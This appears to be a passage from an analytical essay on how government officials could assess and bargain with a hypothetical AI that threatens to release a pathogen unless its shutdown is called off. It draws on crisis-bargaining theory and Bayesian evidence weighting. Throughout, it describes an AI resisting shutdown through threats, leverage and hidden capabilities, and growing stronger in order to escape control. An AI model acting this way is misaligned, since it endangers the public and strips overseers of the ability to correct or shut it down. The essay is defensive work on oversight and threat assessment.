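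Max Abrahms found a "credibility paradox" in terrorism. Extreme violence makes a group's threats more believable, but people tend to infer extreme aims from extreme methods, so they doubt that concessions would satisfy the group. Abrahms treats this inference as a bias. For an AI, it is partly sound, because an AI that places no value on human life is more likely both to carry out its threat and to break its promise not to release the pathogen.

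Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, built a model in which threats are widely useful because they help a state get a better deal among the outcomes both sides prefer to war. In their model, assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, either because the sides place too little value on the outcomes between total victory and total defeat or because power is shifting between them.

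An AI facing shutdown could meet both conditions, since it may place little value on operating under restrictions and may be growing stronger. But the model assumes that leaders face audience costs when they break a public assurance, and an AI may have no audience that would punish it.

### Promises from an AI that is growing stronger

Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, including its border fortifications, to Germany in 1938. Hitler had said he would make no more territorial demands in Europe, but the concession made his next demand harder to resist. Germany occupied most of the rest of the country within six months.

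Goldstein expects the same difficulty between humans and AIs. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. An AI that accepts a bargain today may be able to get much better terms next year, and nothing in the bargain stops it from demanding them. Knowing this, a government may prefer to fight while it is still stronger.

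His model has two rounds, and whoever wins a war in the first also takes the second. Suppose each round is worth 100, war destroys 20% of whatever is at stake, and the government's chance of winning is 80% now but will be 20% later. If the government fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 200 = 128. If it makes peace, the most it can get in the first round is 100. In the second round, the AI only needs to offer what the government could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. Peace is therefore worth at most 116, so the government should fight even if the AI offers it everything in the first round.

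A bargain would be possible if the government's chance of winning fell only to 50%, because peace could then be worth up to 140. It would also be possible if the war destroyed 40% instead of 20%, because fighting now would be worth 96 and peace up to 112. So fear of a pandemic can lead a government to accept a bargain that it expects the AI to reopen, though in the second case the AI would still have to give up at least 84 of the first 100.

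Goldstein also notes that some bargains themselves shift power. For example, an AI becomes weaker by accepting an off-switch, as does a government by giving one up. The demand in the hypothetical case is similar, since officials who agree never to shut the AI down lose their main way to punish it for breaking its word. A temporary delay that leaves the shutdown controls in place concedes much less.

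An AI's growth also affects the compliance rule, which assumes that a release would be equally bad whenever it happened. If the AI releases the pathogen after it has learned to run without human help, people may have no chance of regaining control. Suppose the loss would then be 300 instead of 100. With the chances in the first row of the table, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 if officials refuse and 0.1 × 300 = 30 if they obey, so conceding no longer reduces it.

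### What could make the AI's promise believable

As Patell and Guest argue, ordinary audience costs would probably be too small to hold a state to its promises once powerful AI had given it a decisive advantage over its rivals. Such a state might no longer care much what others thought of it.

Sunk costs do not help officials judge the AI's promise either. They can show resolve because a resolved sender gains more from being believed than a bluffer does, but when the sender promises restraint, a dishonest sender gains more than an honest one. Suppose being left alone is worth 3 to an AI that would keep its promise and 10 to one that would use the time to take control. The second AI would accept any loss that the first would, so officials cannot treat the loss as evidence that the AI will keep its promise.

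A penalty could deter the AI from breaking its promise, but only if it outweighed the 7 that the AI would gain. If the AI thought it had an 80% chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty would have to be more than 35.

One way to create such a penalty is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the promise is broken. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. An AI could similarly agree to run only on machines that a neutral party could switch off. Losing those machines would matter little to an AI with copies elsewhere, and a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to take them back.

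Giving up the means of harm would be more convincing than any penalty. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee because it removes the option instead of penalizing it. Suppose the AI in the second row of the table hands over its weapon, and officials think there is a 20% chance that it has kept another. The chance of a release if they obey falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Conceding would then avoid a loss of 25, so officials should accept.

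To reach that 20%, officials would have to establish that the weapon they know about is gone and that no other exists. The second is much harder, just as it is hard for a state to prove that it has no secret AI systems. An AI that obtained one weapon might be able to obtain another. Even an honest promise may not last. Patell and Guest warn that a state's aims can change as it becomes more powerful, and that an AI bound by a guarantee might help build a successor that is not.

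Once the AI had disarmed, officials could shut it down, so it would also need a believable promise from them not to. It would have reason to doubt such a promise, since American and British air power helped topple Qaddafi eight years after he gave up Libya's nuclear programme. An AI might therefore refuse to disarm even if it meant to keep its own word, so a refusal wouldn't prove bad faith.

A promise does not have to be perfect or permanent to be useful. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes. If officials expect to find the weapon or prepare hospitals within a month, a promise that will probably hold for that long could justify giving in. It would not if the AI will gain more from the month than they will.

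### Answering with a counter-threat

Officials could also refuse and threaten the AI in return, for instance by saying they will delete every copy of it they can find. In the nuclear crises that Payne simulated between language models, threats more often led the opponent to escalate in turn than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible.

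The game's scoring may have encouraged this, so the results are weak evidence of how a misaligned AI would respond. They are still a reason not to assume it would yield to a stronger threat. If a counter-threat would make the AI more likely to release the pathogen, officials who have decided to refuse would do better to refuse without making one.

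## One threat assessed from start to finish

An analyst still has to combine the answers to these questions into one estimate. The hypothetical case can show how, but its probabilities are invented, so only the method would carry over to a real threat.

### The starting estimate

The officials want to know the chance that the AI is both able (it has a usable pathogen) and resolved (it would release the pathogen if they shut it down). An AI with a working release device counts as resolved here.

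Earlier calculations used a 50% chance that the AI has the weapon. This assessment starts at 25%, the officials' estimate before the specialists have examined anything. With a 20% chance of resolve, the starting estimate that the AI has both the weapon and the resolve is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The officials know who sent this threat, so the fact that nearly all anonymous threats have been hoaxes is no reason to lower the estimate.

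In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AIs in the same position, 50 have a weapon and would use it, 200 have one but would back down, and 750 have none.

### What the threat adds

Suppose an armed, resolved AI would threaten openly half the time and otherwise stay quiet, perhaps because a threat gives officials time to prepare. If the AI was securely hidden, it would give up valuable cover by threatening, so a bluffer might threaten only one time in ten. The officials would then hear from 25 of the 50 armed, resolved AIs and 95 of the other 950. The threat multiplies the odds by 5, and the estimate rises to 25 in 120, or about 21%.

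In the hypothetical case, however, the AI already faced shutdown and had little cover left to lose. If a bluffer in that position would threaten four times in ten, the officials would hear from 380 bluffers as well as the 25. The threat then multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the estimate reaches about 6%. (Earlier, both types were certain to threaten, so the factor was 1. The 1.25 allows for the little cover the AI still had.)

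The officials might learn these facts in the wrong order. Suppose they read the threat on Monday, assume the AI thought it was still hidden, and settle on 21%. On Tuesday they discover that it had seen the shutdown order before it wrote to them. They should lower their estimate back to 6%, because the AI's desperation now largely explains the threat.

Psychologists call this "explaining away", and people find it difficult. Someone who sees a wet lawn may suspect both rain and the sprinkler, but once they learn that it rained, they should suspect the sprinkler no more than on any other day. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, gave a problem of this kind to volunteers recruited through Monash University in Australia. When new evidence explained away the old, people working alone averaged 2.8 points out of 16. They also earned points for written justifications, which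 people often leave incomplete, so the score probably understates how well they reasoned.

### A claim, a vow and a private message

The AI now claims that its software will release the pathogen automatically if anyone shuts it down, and the officials cannot check this. Suppose that five of the 25 armed, resolved AIs that made threats have such software and would all announce it, and that half of all the other AIs would falsely claim to have it. The officials would then hear the claim from 15 of the 25 (60%) and from 190 of the 380 bluffers (50%). The ratio of these rates is 1.2, which raises the estimated probability that this AI is armed and resolved from about 6% to about 7%. The true increase may be even smaller, because the ratio would fall to 1 if every AI made the claim.

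Next, the AI vows in public that it will never back down. With no audience to punish it and little reputation to protect, a bluffer would make the vow as readily as a resolved AI, so the factor is 1. The vow may still feel like evidence to the officials. In *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter of his CIA book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer warns that vivid information often influences people more than its value as evidence warrants, and a broadcast vow to start a pandemic is vivid.

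Finally, the AI writes privately to the head of government, suggesting that the shutdown could be postponed in secret. Secrecy may make it easier for the officials to concede, but a bluffer would offer it too, so this factor is also 1.

The whole calculation is:

1/19 × 1.25 × 1.2 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.079

These odds correspond to a probability of about 7%. If a release causes a loss of 100 and conceding causes a loss of 10, as first assumed for the compliance rule, the officials should refuse. A much worse pandemic could change that conclusion.

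### When three signs have one cause

Suppose that, before any threat arrived, the officials had learned that a large archive of the AI's research had disappeared, a log had recorded a deletion, and a technician had reported that the AI's main project had stopped. Each sign alone would multiply the odds by 3. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, raising the estimate from 5% to about 59%.

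But a single act, the AI's deletion of its archive, could have produced all three. If a resolved AI would delete its archive 60% of the time and a bluffer 20%, the deletion triples the odds that the AI is resolved, however many traces it leaves. The estimate should rise only to about 14%.

Even that assumes the deletion really happened. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* gives a formula for several reports that all bear on the question through one event. Without its logarithm, it is:

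combined factor = [p + 1/(L − 1)] / [q + 1/(L − 1)]

Here p is the chance that a resolved AI would delete the archive, 0.6, and q is the chance that a bluffer would, 0.2. L measures how strongly the reports together indicate that the archive was deleted. If each report is four times as likely when the archive has been deleted as when it has not, L is 4 after one report, 16 after two and 64 after three.

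| Reports of the deletion | Combined factor | Estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.75 | 8% |
| Two | 2.5 | 12% |
| Three | 2.85 | 13% |
| Deletion certain | 3 | 14% |

The third report adds very little. The first adds less than the full factor of 3, because it might be wrong. Heuer observes that analysts tend to either fully accept or fully reject a doubtful report, and that fully accepting it makes them overconfident.

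Evidence can also overlap partially. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators of whether an AI is conscious, acknowledges a risk of double counting and illustrates it with newspapers. A second copy of the same newspaper confirms nothing. Two newspapers that rely on the same wire report provide more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two newspapers that did their own reporting.

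*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes two investigators examining a plane crash that is equally likely to have been sabotage or an accident. Each investigator is wrong 20% of the time. If both independently report sabotage, each report multiplies the odds of sabotage by 4, and the probability of sabotage rises to 94%. If one investigator instead reads the other's report first, her error rate halves when that report is right and doubles when it is wrong. She would agree with a correct report of sabotage 90% of the time and an incorrect one 40% of the time. Her agreement would therefore multiply the odds by only 2.25, and the probability of sabotage would be 90%.

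Those two results are close because the starting probability was high. If it had been 5%, the same reports would have raised it to 46% if they were independent and 32% if they were not.

Overlap can also make a report more informative. If the investigator reads her colleague's view that the crash was an accident and still reports sabotage, the probability of sabotage given both reports is 60%, compared with 50% if she had never seen that view. Similarly, if an analyst reads a good case that the AI is bluffing and still thinks the threat is real, the analyst's judgment may deserve extra weight.

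Officials might also ask an AI tool for a second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who mistakes agreement with the tool for independent confirmation. If the analyst and the tool have read the same server logs, they may agree because both made the same error.

### How well people allow for shared causes

People can notice that evidence overlaps and still fail to allow for it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people one medical and one criminal case in which two experts agreed. In one of the cases, the second expert had read the first's report. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second expert's dependence on the first at 46 on average when he had read the report and 11 when he had not. Yet their final probabilities averaged about 84% and 87% respectively, and the difference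 was not significant.

Warning analysts about double counting may do little good. Heuer, in material from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, compares cognitive biases to optical illusions, which remain convincing even to someone who knows about them. It would be safer to make analysts write down a separate, reduced factor for each piece of evidence that overlaps with another.

Software may help too. Korb and colleagues tested a system, developed with US intelligence funding, in which small teams draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, and the software calculates the probabilities. On a two-part problem about a cyberattack, designed around dependent evidence, people working alone without the software averaged 2.2 points out of 22 on the first part and 3.0 out of 16 on the second. Teams using the software averaged 5.0 and 5.4, which is clearly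 better but still less than half the points. Some or all of the improvement may have come from working in a team rather than from the software.

These experiments used members of the public, and much less is known about working analysts. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* supports training, but notes that there are few behavioural studies of analysts' judgement. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, most of the Dutch analysts in the study weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis and considered how credible that evidence was. This is encouraging, but an analyst who considers both sides fairly can still count one cause three times.

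American intelligence agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of a commission's report. The commission found that the president's daily briefings had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, partly by repeating questionable data. Officials who read about the AI's deleted archive in four briefings could likewise mistake repetition for further evidence.

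A Bayesian network may not solve this during a crisis. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) argue in *The problem of dependency* that current networks work well with a few sources but can't properly represent a group whose members all talk to one another. Officials from several agencies would be such a group, so it makes sense to collect their estimates before they confer.

### Errors about cost, ability and silence

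Suppose the AI also destroys $10 million in stolen cryptocurrency. An analyst who imagines a person doing this might think a resolved sender would do it 60% of the time and a bluffer 10%. Those rates give a factor of 6, which would raise the estimate from 7% to 32%. But an AI facing shutdown expects to lose the money anyway. If half of bluffers would destroy it, the factor is 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 9%.

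Proof of ability is more useful, but officials can easily read too much into it. If specialists confirm that the AI has the weapon, officials can rule out every unarmed AI. Of the 205 AIs that made both the threat and the claim about automatic release, 55 are armed, of which 15 are resolved and 40 would back down. The estimated chance that the AI is armed and resolved therefore rises from 7% to 27%. Officials who treated the weapon as proof of resolve would put that chance near 100%, even though the AI would probably still back down.

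If the AI facing shutdown had sent no threat, the estimated chance that it was armed and resolved would have fallen only from 5% to about 4%, because the silent group includes 25 armed, resolved AIs and 570 others. Officials who took silence for weakness might go ahead with the shutdown without preparing for a release, even though most of the original risk remained.

### Which inputs matter most

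The factor for the threat itself is the least certain, because it depends on how often a bluffer would make such a threat. The table varies this factor and the starting estimate, but keeps the factor for the claim of automatic release at 1.2.

| Starting estimate | Threat factor of 1 | Threat factor of 1.25 | Threat factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 6% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 40% |
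| 20% | 23% | 27% | 60% |

The starting estimate affects the result most. Raising it from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25, while going from the lowest threat factor to the highest multiplies them by 5. The officials can narrow the range of possible threat factors by finding out what information the AI had when it wrote the message. If that included the shutdown order, the right-hand column no longer applies.

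The starting estimate combines ability and resolve, and resolve is harder to estimate. Better information about the weapon could at most quadruple the estimate, by raising the 25% for ability to 100%. The 20% for resolve isn't based on any record of past cases, and reasonable analysts might put it anywhere from 2% to 60%. They would do better to debate what the AI could gain from a release after its shutdown had begun than to debate the wording of its messages.

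The estimate would rise most if a reliable inspection showed that the AI has a working release device that is connected to a usable weapon and that the AI cannot switch off. Of the 205 AIs that claimed to have a device, five really do. If inspectors confirmed real devices 90% of the time and reported nonexistent ones 1% of the time, they would report devices for about 4.5 of the five AIs that have one and two of the 200 that don't. The estimate would then rise from 7% to about 71%. If they reported nonexistent devices 30% of the time, it would reach only 12%.

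An official who assumed that an AI could not commit itself because it has no voters would see no reason to order that inspection and would keep their estimate at 7%.
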